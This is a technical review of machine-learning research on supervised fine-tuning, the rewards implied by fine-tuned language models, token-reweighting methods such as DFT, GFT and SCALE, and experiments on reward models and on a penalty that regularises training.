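The sum runs over complete responses and D² is averaged over prompts. Maximum likelihood keeps D² below 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. The length H appears in neither bound.

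The proof compares the two policies over a whole response. If the model never departs from the demonstrator's response, it loses nothing, and if it departs anywhere, it loses at most R. The shortfall is therefore at most R times the probability of any departure. That probability is the same whether the demonstrator or the model writes the prefixes, because the prefixes are identical until the first departure, so demonstrations alone are enough to control it.

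The older argument multiplies two worst cases that cannot occur together here. The error rate L reaches log|Π|/n only if mistakes cluster, so that a few responses are wrong almost throughout. But a mistake reduces the reward by the full R only if it is the only one in its response. In the example above, mistakes do compound, but the error rate would fall below one in 1,000 as the responses got longer. With the same number of demonstrations, the chance that a response contains any mistake has a fixed upper limit, so isolated mistakes must become rarer per token.

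The result depends on several assumptions:

- The network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly.
- Training finds the policy with the highest likelihood.
- The positions in a response share parameters, as they do in a transformer, so that log|Π| does not grow with length. Without sharing, the bound gains a factor of H.
- The total reward has a fixed range, as when a checker marks the final answer. If every token can earn a point, the requirement grows in proportion to length.

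A demonstrator who always gives the same response is also a poor model of most datasets, because people vary their answers. When the demonstrator varies, the main term becomes √(σ² log|Π|/n), where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices affect the reward. If the only reward is a single mark for the final answer, length still does not matter, but halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every token earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even one that questions the demonstrator during training. The number grows in proportion to length if no single action changes the expected reward by more than a fixed amount.

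If the network cannot represent the demonstrator, the guarantee depends on how the mismatch is measured. Foster and colleagues' bound does not depend on response length when the χ² divergence between the demonstrator's and the network's distributions over complete responses is small. But that divergence usually grows with length. A divergence of 0.001 at every token compounds to 0.65 over 500 tokens and 1.7 over 1,000.

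Their experiments used one neural network to imitate another of the same design, which guaranteed that the learner could represent the demonstrator. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall stayed level or fell as episodes got longer, and in a car-racing task it depended only mildly on length. In the fourth task, where a transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, the shortfall rose with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this rise to the demonstrator, which by their measure had to be more complex for longer sequences. Writing is more like the bracket task than the walking task, because longer proofs and programs are usually harder.

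Zeng and colleagues cite the newer result when they describe SFT, and a 2011 version of the older, quadratic bound when they argue for the two-level method. The two results are compatible because they start from different quantities. The older bound takes the error rate per token as given and holds for any learner. The newer one derives the chance of a mistake from the number of demonstrations, for a learner that maximises likelihood exactly. Zeng and colleagues object that exact maximisation is impossible for policy classes such as neural networks, and they know of no study of how the remaining optimisation errors affect performance.

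The quadratic bound is therefore a reason to worry about SFT when the training or the network is inadequate. It is a weaker reason to prefer the two-level method, which also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations and must train two networks to do so.

### Mistakes that a model cannot undo

Methods such as DAgger help because the learner sees its own mistakes and practises recovering from them. Swamy and colleagues point out that this reasoning does not obviously apply to language models, which can only add tokens, so a wrong token stays in every later prefix.

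In Wulfmeier and colleagues' navigation test, online training had a clear advantage only when the agent could return after a mistake. The test has only a few states, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a language model. Text also allows partial recovery. A model cannot delete a wrong step in a calculation, but it can write that the step was wrong and redo it, and the final answer may be just as good. Demonstrations without mistakes contain no examples of such corrections, so a model could still learn something from practicing on its own text that the demonstrations do not teach.

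### When learning a reward first can still help

Swamy and colleagues' equivalence proofs imply that a reward model adds nothing when it can represent exactly the same rankings as the policy. But in practice, methods that learn a reward and then train on the model's own samples often do better than direct likelihood training. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues compared two versions of DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of open models from 2023.

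The offline version trained directly on human comparisons. The online version trained on new preference pairs. A reward model trained on the same human comparisons scored 25 sampled summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. Both versions started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps with the same settings. The online version did better with GPT-4o as the judge.

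They then tested possible explanations. Almost tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the search easier. Online training also improved a DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single source, so the reward model's advantage did not depend on varied data.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward only has to specify that a route must reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to specify the right direction in every cell. In the summary experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Reward models that gave one overall score were also more accurate on held-out comparisons than models whose score had to be a sum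 of token log-probabilities.

On this account, learning a reward first helps when a simple reward explains the data, the reward network learns simple rewards from fewer examples, and RL finds a near-optimal policy for that reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage procedure then finds the most likely policy among those optimal for simple rewards.

They expect analogous arguments to hold for demonstrations, but there a simple reward may only recognise the author.

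### The SFT update as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, look for the fault in the training update. In RL, a model samples responses, and the policy gradient raises the log-probability of each one in proportion to its reward:

∇J = E[r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)], averaged over responses y sampled from π

SFT uses no samples. For a demonstrated response y\*, its update follows ∇log π(y\*|x). To compare the two, write the SFT update as a sum over all responses in which only y\* counts, then multiply and divide by π(y|x):

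∇log π(y\*|x) = Σ 1[y = y\*] ∇log π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) × (1[y = y\*]/π(y|x)) × ∇log π(y|x)

The indicator 1[y = y\*] is one if y matches the demonstration exactly and zero otherwise. A sum weighted by π(y|x) is an average over the model's own samples, so

∇log π(y\*|x) = E[(1/π(y|x)) × 1[y = y\*] × ∇log π(y|x)]

The SFT update is therefore a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match, weighted by 1/π.

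This exact-match reward differs from the implied reward of the finished model. Suppose the demonstrated answer to a question about the US capital is "Washington, DC". The trained model gives that answer a probability of 0.4 and "Washington" a probability of 0.3. The reward in the update is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, both before and after training. The implied rewards of the two answers differ by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, and change whenever the model does. For a new question with no demonstration, the exact-match reward is undefined, but the implied reward can score any answer. A flaw in the update's weighting therefore does not show whether the implied reward is well defined or useful.

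Wu and colleagues regard the weight, 1/π, as the flaw. It is very large when the model gives the demonstrated response a low probability, which they say produces excessive gradients and makes the model overfit rare examples. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) call this effect gradient explosion in *GFT*.

The identity does not show that the gradient explodes. If responses were sampled from the model, one with a weight of 1/π would appear with probability π, so the two factors would cancel on average, but SFT does not sample from the model. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's logit as π − 1, which is never larger than 1 in size. The real issue is that SFT pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

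### Reweighting the tokens

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token:

L = −Σ sg[π(a_t|s_t)] log π(a_t|s_t)

The symbol sg means that training treats the bracketed factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Applying the correction to whole responses would be numerically unstable, so DFT applies it token by token, with prefixes that still come from the demonstrations.

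The table gives the resulting push on a demonstrated token's logit. The last column uses the rule in GFT, which multiplies by the token's probability only when that probability is below a threshold, here 0.2 for illustration.

| Token's probability | SFT | DFT | GFT's threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
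| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DFT makes the largest updates on tokens to which the model gives an intermediate probability, and very small updates on those it gives a very low one. Wu and colleagues contrast this with focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. They argue that underfitting was the main problem when focal loss appeared, while large language models are more prone to memorising.

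DFT also changes the training objective. Because π∇log π equals ∇π, it maximises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms (this calculation is not in the paper). If nine out of ten demonstrators answer with one token and the tenth with another, SFT settles at 90% for the common answer, but DFT keeps pushing its probability towards 100%. The penalty on implied rewards has the opposite effect and moves the model towards the rarer answer.

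Maximising the sum of probabilities is the same as minimising the expected number of wrong tokens on the demonstrator's prefixes, which is the error measure in the older analysis of compounding mistakes. DFT removes the logarithm that Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires, so the two groups disagree about the SFT loss.

Wu and colleagues trained five models, all from 2024, on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

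| Model | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On the harder problems of Olympiad Bench, SFT lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. The gain over SFT was largest for the two Qwen models, which were already the strongest at mathematics. This is consistent with DFT mostly reinforcing outputs to which a model already gives high probability. Wu and colleagues also report gains on code generation and on mathematics problems with images.

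Part of DFT's advantage may come from how Wu and colleagues sampled answers. They used a temperature of 1.0, which draws tokens at the model's own probabilities, so a model that concentrates probability on its most likely answer strays from it less often. Gan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On problems from the MATH benchmark, they measured 64% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DFT, close to Wu and colleagues' 65%. But their SFT version scored 61% instead of 44%, and the untrained model 47% instead of 32%. DFT's lead over SFT was therefore less than 4 points instead of 21, which could be due to the sampling settings or another difference between the evaluations.

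### What reweighting cannot fix

Gan and colleagues accept the policy-gradient identity but see a second fault in its reward. The reward is zero for everything except the demonstration, so the model never learns that one alternative is better than another. Changing the weights does not help.

Group Fine-Tuning (GFT) collects eight responses to each question: one demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model itself. Each response gets a rule-based reward. GFT subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the rest. A threshold rule limits the size of the updates on unlikely tokens.

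Gan and colleagues trained GFT on 10,000 questions and the single-response methods on 100,000. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 53.6% with SFT, 56.8% with DFT and 61.8% with GFT. GRPO, an RL method that also compares responses within a group, reached 58.8%. The differences were much smaller for DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, which scored 40.0% with SFT, 40.8% with DFT and 41.3% with GFT.

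GFT needs a way to score responses, though the score need not come from a learned reward. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, but a dataset of essays or advice usually contains only the demonstrations. The GFT results are therefore stronger evidence for comparing responses than for correcting SFT's weights.

Li, He and colleagues make a different objection, about unlikely tokens. A demonstrated token may have a low probability because the model is uncertain and has something to learn, or because it gives a sound alternative high probability and the demonstration is idiosyncratic or wrong. In both cases, SFT updates the model strongly and DFT updates it weakly, so DFT limits learning from new information as well as from noise. Another method, EAFT, is meant to distinguish the two cases by also measuring the model's uncertainty.

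They also prove that no method that multiplies a token's loss by a weight of zero or more can reverse the push towards a demonstrated token, even if the token is a mistake. Such a weight can only strengthen, weaken or remove that push.

Their alternative, SCALE, runs ordinary SFT, freezes both the original model and the changes that SFT made, and then learns a multiplier for each change at each token. A multiplier of 1 keeps the change, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 exaggerates it. The multipliers are trained only to make the model's next-token predictions less uncertain. SCALE's average mathematics accuracy was higher than DFT's by 5.03 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 6.08 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.91 with Qwen3-4B-Base.

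SCALE needs neither a reward model nor a checker, but lower uncertainty does not always mean higher accuracy. Li, He and colleagues work through a case with two possible answers, where reducing the model's uncertainty strengthens the changes that support whichever answer it already favours, even if that answer is wrong.

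## Whether rewards read from fine-tuned models judge responses well

A reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still rate new responses inaccurately. Researchers have tested rewards from fine-tuned models by comparing them with automatic quality scores, using them to pick the better of two responses, and training models on them. In each kind of test, the log-probability of a plain SFT model did worse than some alternative, but most of the comparisons changed several things at once.

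### Correlation with task scores

In 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether the implied reward rises and falls with the quality of a response. They worked with two families of Google models, T5 and PaLM 2, at sizes from 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The correlation test covers the three tasks on which they trained Gecko, a small version of PaLM 2:

- summarising Reddit posts, where ROUGE scores count the words and phrases shared with a human summary
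- translating English into German, where BLEU and ChrF measure overlap with a human translation in words and in characters
- solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, where only the final number counts

Each model generated responses to the validation prompts, and Wulfmeier and colleagues added up the implied rewards of the tokens in each response. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between these totals and the quality scores. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

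| Task | Quality score | With the penalty | Plain SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Summaries | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Summaries | ROUGE-Lsum | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Translation | ChrF | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics | Accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics | Accuracy without a calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The penalty weight λ was 0.5 for summaries and 0.1 for the other tasks. For translation, the correlation increased with λ.

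Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the correlation for mathematics is low because most tokens in a solution have no effect on its score. Right-or-wrong scoring also limits the correlation because it produces many ties. If one answer in ten is right, even a perfect reward can reach only 0.52.

The models in the two columns differed in their training data as well as in the penalty. The penalised models also trained on their own samples, which made up a tenth of the mixture, and the penalty covered those samples too. With λ = 0 the samples drop out of the loss, so the plain SFT model learned from demonstrations alone. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the samples were important for consistent correlations across all tasks. The table therefore doesn't show the penalty's effect when models train only on demonstrations.

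The test also pools responses to different prompts. Without a discount, the total implied reward of a response is log π(y|x) + V(x), and SFT leaves V(x) free. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Summary | Log-probability | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Short post, first summary | −20 | 0.3 |
| Short post, second summary | −25 | 0.2 |
| Long post, first summary | −60 | 0.5 |
| Long post, second summary | −65 | 0.4 |

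For each post, the model gives the better summary a higher probability. But if V(x) is zero for both posts, the pooled rank correlation is −0.6. Adding 100 to V(x) for the long post raises the correlation to 1 without changing the model's probabilities.

The penalty puts different prompts on a common scale, which may explain some of the gap between 0.64 and −0.05 without any better ranking of the responses to a given post. Sampling several responses per prompt and computing the correlation within each prompt would remove V(x) from the comparison.

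ROUGE, BLEU and ChrF also measure resemblance to a human reference, which is what the models learned to imitate. A reward could correlate well with these metrics and still miss a factual error. Of the three tasks, only mathematics has a standard of quality that doesn't depend on wording, and it has the lowest correlation.

### Ranking pairs of responses

RewardBench is a public benchmark of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, so random guessing would score about 50%. V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cannot affect their ranking.

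Zeng, Viano and colleagues used RewardBench to compare three rewards learned from UltraChat, a large set of AI-generated dialogues. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which had already gone through SFT on UltraChat:

- log π_SFT(y|x), the log-probability under the SFT model
- log [π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)], where π is the model after self-play fine-tuning (SPIN)
- the score from a separate reward network, trained to prefer demonstrations to the policy's own samples

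The separate network was more accurate than the other two. In 2025, Zeng, Liu and colleagues had also reported gains on a public reward benchmark from demonstrations alone. But the SFT reward was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because a plain log-probability favours short responses and Zeng, Viano and colleagues did not subtract a reference model's log-probability to offset this.

They also trained rewards on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The first two rows below use the same comparisons but differ in how they compute the reward. For the third, they also trained the separate network on UltraChat demonstrations, using the base model's samples as the rejected responses.

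| Reward | Difficult chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average, including easier chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability ratio from DPO | 55.9 | 64.1 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| Separate network | 56.6 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| Separate network, with demonstrations added | 55.4 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 72.6 |

The ratio from DPO was barely better than guessing on average, while a separate network trained on the same comparisons was right 71% of the time. Training on demonstrations improved how well the network ranked responses to reasoning problems, but made little difference for difficult chat or safety.

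Li, Xu and colleagues make the broadest claim for rewards inside language models, but their experiments address a somewhat different question. According to Li and colleagues, that work extracts rewards for whole sentences, often from instruction-tuned models, and studies how well those rewards transfer between domains. Many instruction-tuned models have also had preference training, so a good ranking from one would not show that imitation alone had produced it.

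### Why probabilities can reward wording over meaning

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why the form of the reward matters so much. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same preference data and loss. One scores a response with a separate head, a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole response into a single number. The other scores it as β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

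They used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Separate head (%) | Log-probability ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
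| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The separate head did better when the test responses resembled the training responses in meaning but used different words. The ratio did better when the model was trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code. It had no such advantage when the training and test subjects were swapped, and both kinds of reward were then close to chance. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of the ratio's advantage to future work.

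A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording. Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four replies that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward learned to rank these replies perfectly. On unseen paraphrases of the replies, the separate head was still right every time, but the ratio was right only about 2% of the time, so it almost always preferred disagreement.

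This happens because training changes the two kinds of score differently. An update to the separate head raises the score of a new response if its internal representation resembles that of the preferred response, whatever words it contains. When the reward comes from token probabilities, raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that could have appeared in its place. The most plausible replacements are often words with a similar meaning, so training can lower the reward for a paraphrase of the preferred response.

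Razin and colleagues also prove that a model with a probability-based reward need not learn to write good responses in order to recognise them. This contradicts a competing explanation, that such rewards are at a disadvantage because the model must learn to do both. The ratio can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the model's chance of writing a correct response rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 3, a chance of one in a billion rises to no more than about one in 50 million.

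They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the goal is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A 1-billion-parameter model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the separate head, but never produced a valid route itself. This result weakens one argument for separate reward models, made by Swamy and colleagues, which relies on the difference between judging and writing. Razin and colleagues accept that this difference may still affect models trained with those rewards.

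Their reward models learned from preferences, whereas SFT has no rejected responses, so the accuracies in the table do not carry over to SFT. The same mechanism still applies, and a short calculation that is not in the paper suggests that SFT may be more vulnerable to it. The calculation assumes one-token responses and fixed internal representations. An SFT step then raises the logit of the demonstrated token and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its own probability.

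Suppose the demonstrated reply is "Yes", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.3 and "No" 0.2. A supervised fine-tuning step lowers the logit of "Sure" by 0.3 units and that of "No" by 0.2, so "Sure" becomes less likely relative to "No" even though it agrees with the demonstration. Preference training with "Yes" preferred to "No" lowers the logit of "No" and leaves that of "Sure" unchanged.

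In a real network the representations change too, and a large demonstration dataset may include both "Yes" and "Sure" as replies to similar questions, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect in SFT models. The effect should be larger for rewards that subtract a reference model, because they measure only what fine-tuning changed. log π_SFT also includes what the model learned about alternative wordings in pretraining.

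These results also suggest another explanation for why the reward that Zeng, Viano and colleagues learned by IRL beat two rewards computed from probabilities on RewardBench. Its lead could come from its separate head rather than from requiring the policy to be optimal for a reward.

### Choosing among several candidates

Separate reward models trained on demonstration data have also done well at picking the best of several sampled responses. Sun and van der Schaar tested this in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), using demonstrations written by GPT-4. Their most successful reward model was a classifier trained to distinguish the SFT model's responses from the initial model's. The classifier's choices scored at least as high as those of a reward model trained on human preferences, according to an independent reward model that they treated as the true standard.

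With GPT-4 as the judge, the classifier's choices beat the SFT model's ordinary responses in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost in 18%. The choices of the reward model trained on human preferences won 49% and lost 25%. On helpfulness, the classifier's choices won 93% of comparisons and the reward model's won 94%. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so its judgments may favour a reward learned from them.

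Because this classifier approximates the log-probability ratio of the two models, its success is indirect evidence that the ratio contains useful information about response quality. In July 2026, Wiliński and colleagues reported that reranking candidates with their feature-based reward improved responses from both base and SFT models, though their reward relies on an external scoring model as well as the demonstrations.

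### Training on the reward

Li and colleagues used their checkpoint reward, log π_SFT − log π_ref, to train SFT models further, a method they call Dense-Path REINFORCE. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset of AI-written answers, and reused the same prompts for RL. GPT-4o compared each model's responses after RL with those of its SFT version, with ties counting as half a win. The table gives the win rates on prompts from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA, in that order.

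| Model | Checkpoint subtracted (%) | log π_SFT alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6, 62.5, 62.7 | 49.8, 46.4, 46.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3, 55.2, 59.8 | 46.6, 44.9, 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0, 60.7, 59.3 | 44.5, 40.3, 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7, 58.9, 66.8 | 50.6, 48.1, 48.8 |

The checkpoint reward improved every model, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, also rose by 0.22 to 0.46 points on a ten-point scale. The log-probability alone, log π_SFT, made most models slightly worse, although it is the reward that follows from treating SFT as IRL. The SFT model is already soft-optimal for this reward. The improvement therefore depends on subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability, which the equivalence between SFT and IRL does not require. It also depends on the choice of checkpoint, and the best results came from one about halfway through SFT.

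Li and colleagues credit part of the gain to rewarding each token separately. When they gave the whole reward at the end of the response instead, every model's win rate fell, and Mistral's fell from 61.0% to 46.6% on AlpacaEval. Both versions produce the same update on average, because rewards earned before a token do not depend on that token and cancel out. They also use the same information about quality, so the difference in win rate must come from noise or from details of the RL algorithm.

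Another of their tests is harder to explain. They put the state values back into the reward, making it log π_SFT(a|s) + V(s) − V(s'), and got win rates between 51.8% and 63.5%. As written, this reward leaves out the checkpoint. Its total over a response differs from log π_SFT(y|x) only by V(x), so it should train the model in the same direction, on average, as the log-probability alone, which mostly lost to SFT. The code may have kept the checkpoint in this test, or it may not have set the value of a finished response to zero, in which case that value would change the ranking of responses.

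In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the pretrained model as the reference, gave one reward per response and trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. The RL stage needs prompts but no demonstrated responses, so they fine-tuned on Tulu-v2 and took the RL prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback.

For Mistral-7B, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4 after RL. Extending SFT from two epochs to six lowered the average to 24.2, so the gain did not come just from more training. For LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, compared with 31.1% for PPO with a public reward model trained on preferences. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

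Some of the gain in chat quality may reflect length. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 for UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval reports a plain win rate and one that corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses, and the two moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Plain win rate, SFT → RL (%) | Length-controlled, SFT → RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
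| Mistral-7B | 16.2 → 21.2 | 22.6 → 21.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 14.3 → 23.5 | 19.7 → 19.2 |

One would expect this if RL mainly made the responses longer, since a log-probability ratio can favour longer responses. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward for every token, as Li and colleagues use, but had problems with response length. They found that the reward generalises less well when the pretrained model is small, and warn that poor demonstrations or an overfitted SFT model can also weaken it.

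### Extrapolating the change made by fine-tuning

A short derivation shows what training on such a ratio does. Suppose RL maximises the reward while a KL penalty of weight β keeps the policy close to the SFT model:

max_π E_π[log π_SFT(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] − β KL(π‖π_SFT)

Putting this reward into the general solution for RL with a KL penalty gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × [π_SFT(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^(1/β)

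or, in logarithms,

log π(y|x) = log π_SFT(y|x) + (1/β)[log π_SFT(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

The bracket is the change that fine-tuning made after the reference model. RL adds that change again, multiplied by 1/β. With β = 1 it repeats the change once, and with the values of 0.2 and 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues used for the KL coefficient, it would repeat it five times and twice. (If the penalty pulls towards π_ref instead, β = 1 simply returns the SFT model, and only smaller values extrapolate.)

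In the earlier tree of two-token responses, RL continues the trend from the half-trained checkpoint to the finished SFT model:

| Policy | "ac" and "ad", each | "be" |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SFT model | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| RL, β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| RL, β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| RL, β = 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

If the demonstrators wrote "be" 20% of the time, the SFT model already matched them, and RL moves it away from them. Li and colleagues set the KL weight to 0.00001, so the optimal policy would repeat the change in likelihoods from fine-tuning 100,000 times. It would almost always write the response whose likelihood had grown by the largest factor. Their models stayed useful because training stopped long before reaching that policy, so the length of training and the step size matter as much as the reward.

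Extrapolation helps when SFT has moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)), and SFT has reached only π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/2). The log-probability ratio is then half the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, and RL with β = 1 reproduces the demonstrator exactly.

But the formula amplifies any change that fine-tuning made, even if it was unrelated to the demonstrator's aims. If SFT made responses longer or more formal, RL makes them longer or more formal still, and an AI judge may well prefer the result. So a higher win rate does not by itself show that the ratio has recovered the demonstrator's reward.

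A reward read from a fine-tuned model can improve accuracy even when the fine-tuning itself reduced it. In the experiment with 9,000 added demonstrations, SFT lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 37.3% to 35.2%, but RL on the difference in log-probability between the fine-tuned and pretrained models raised it to 41.4%. This can happen if fine-tuning made correct solutions more likely relative to some common errors, even while other changes lowered the overall score.

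A more direct test would use demonstrations with a known flaw, such as a recurring arithmetic mistake. A reward that captured the demonstrator's aim of solving the problem should penalise the mistake. But if SFT made the mistake more likely, the formula predicts that it will become more common after RL.

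## Whether the added term or constraint produces better models

Models trained with the penalty on implied rewards, or with a separately learned reward, have usually scored higher than the SFT models they were compared with. The gains range from large to barely measurable. They are hard to attribute to the reward because the comparisons also varied how long the model trained, whether it learned from its own text, or how strong the SFT baseline was. All the fine-tuned models in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

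### The penalty in translation

Wulfmeier and colleagues reported the most detailed results for the penalty in 2024, when they fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model to translate English into German. The table gives BLEU scores for runs that used only demonstrations and differed in the penalty weight λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 26.9 | 32.3 |
| 0.05 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
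| 0.1 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| 0.3 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| 0.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 35.7 |
| 0.9 | 28.9 | 34.4 |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 33.7 |

Every penalised model beat plain SFT. The test score of 35.7 is probably partly luck, since the model that achieved it was among the weakest penalised models on the development set. Choosing λ by the development score selects 0.5, which gives a gain of 2.3 points on the test set.

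Two further runs with λ = 0 give a rough idea of the noise. They included the model's own samples, but these don't affect the loss without a penalty, so the runs are equivalent to SFT. The three SFT runs scored between 32.31 and 32.77, a much smaller spread than the gain from the penalty.

The smallest penalty gave almost the whole gain, and stronger ones added little. The penalty may therefore help by making training steadier. If it worked by trading likelihood against some other goal, more weight should change the result more. SFT overfitted on this task, so Wulfmeier and colleagues used early stopping, keeping the model from before its development score declined. The model may have been learning habits of the training translations that the test translations don't share. It was probably not memorising repeated sentences, because one pass through the 285 million examples would take almost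 18 million updates at the listed 16 examples per update.

### Accuracy and diversity

Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained T5 models of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which is higher when a model's outputs are more similar to one another. They ran each experiment three times.

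The penalised models had slightly better task scores than the SFT models and clearly more varied outputs. The accuracy gain was clearer on mathematics than on summaries. Larger models were more accurate but also more repetitive, so a method that adds variety without losing accuracy could become more useful as models get larger.

Another way to get variety is to add an entropy bonus at each token to the SFT loss. When Wulfmeier and colleagues tried this, accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply as the bonus grew, and on XSUM a weight of 0.1 ruined the larger SFT model's output. These results suggest that not every way of encouraging diversity works as well as the penalty. But the entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in context, whereas the offline penalty applies only to tokens that a demonstrator wrote. A more selective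 way of encouraging diversity might have matched the penalty without involving a reward.

The PaLM 2 experiments instead varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model chooses its less likely tokens. At low temperatures, the penalised model did better than SFT on translation, mathematics and Reddit summaries, so lowering SFT's temperature was not enough to close the gap. At settings where both methods scored lower, SFT sometimes had the better combination of quality and variety. The penalised model also depended less on beam search, a slower procedure that keeps several partial responses and extends the most promising ones.

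The extra variety could help if the model is trained further, because different responses give human raters more to compare and RL more to explore. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not train their models further to test this.

### Small datasets

The penalty also helped when demonstrations were scarce. On the smallest subset of XSUM, the SFT model improved at first and then got worse as training continued. The penalised model did not get worse. An entropy bonus did not give the same protection and lowered the task score.

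This is useful in practice, but a developer can also avoid the decline by stopping SFT earlier, so the relevant comparison is between the best SFT checkpoint and the best penalised one. On subsets of GSM8K, the penalised models outperformed the SFT models at every dataset size, which suggests that preventing late overfitting doesn't fully explain their advantage.

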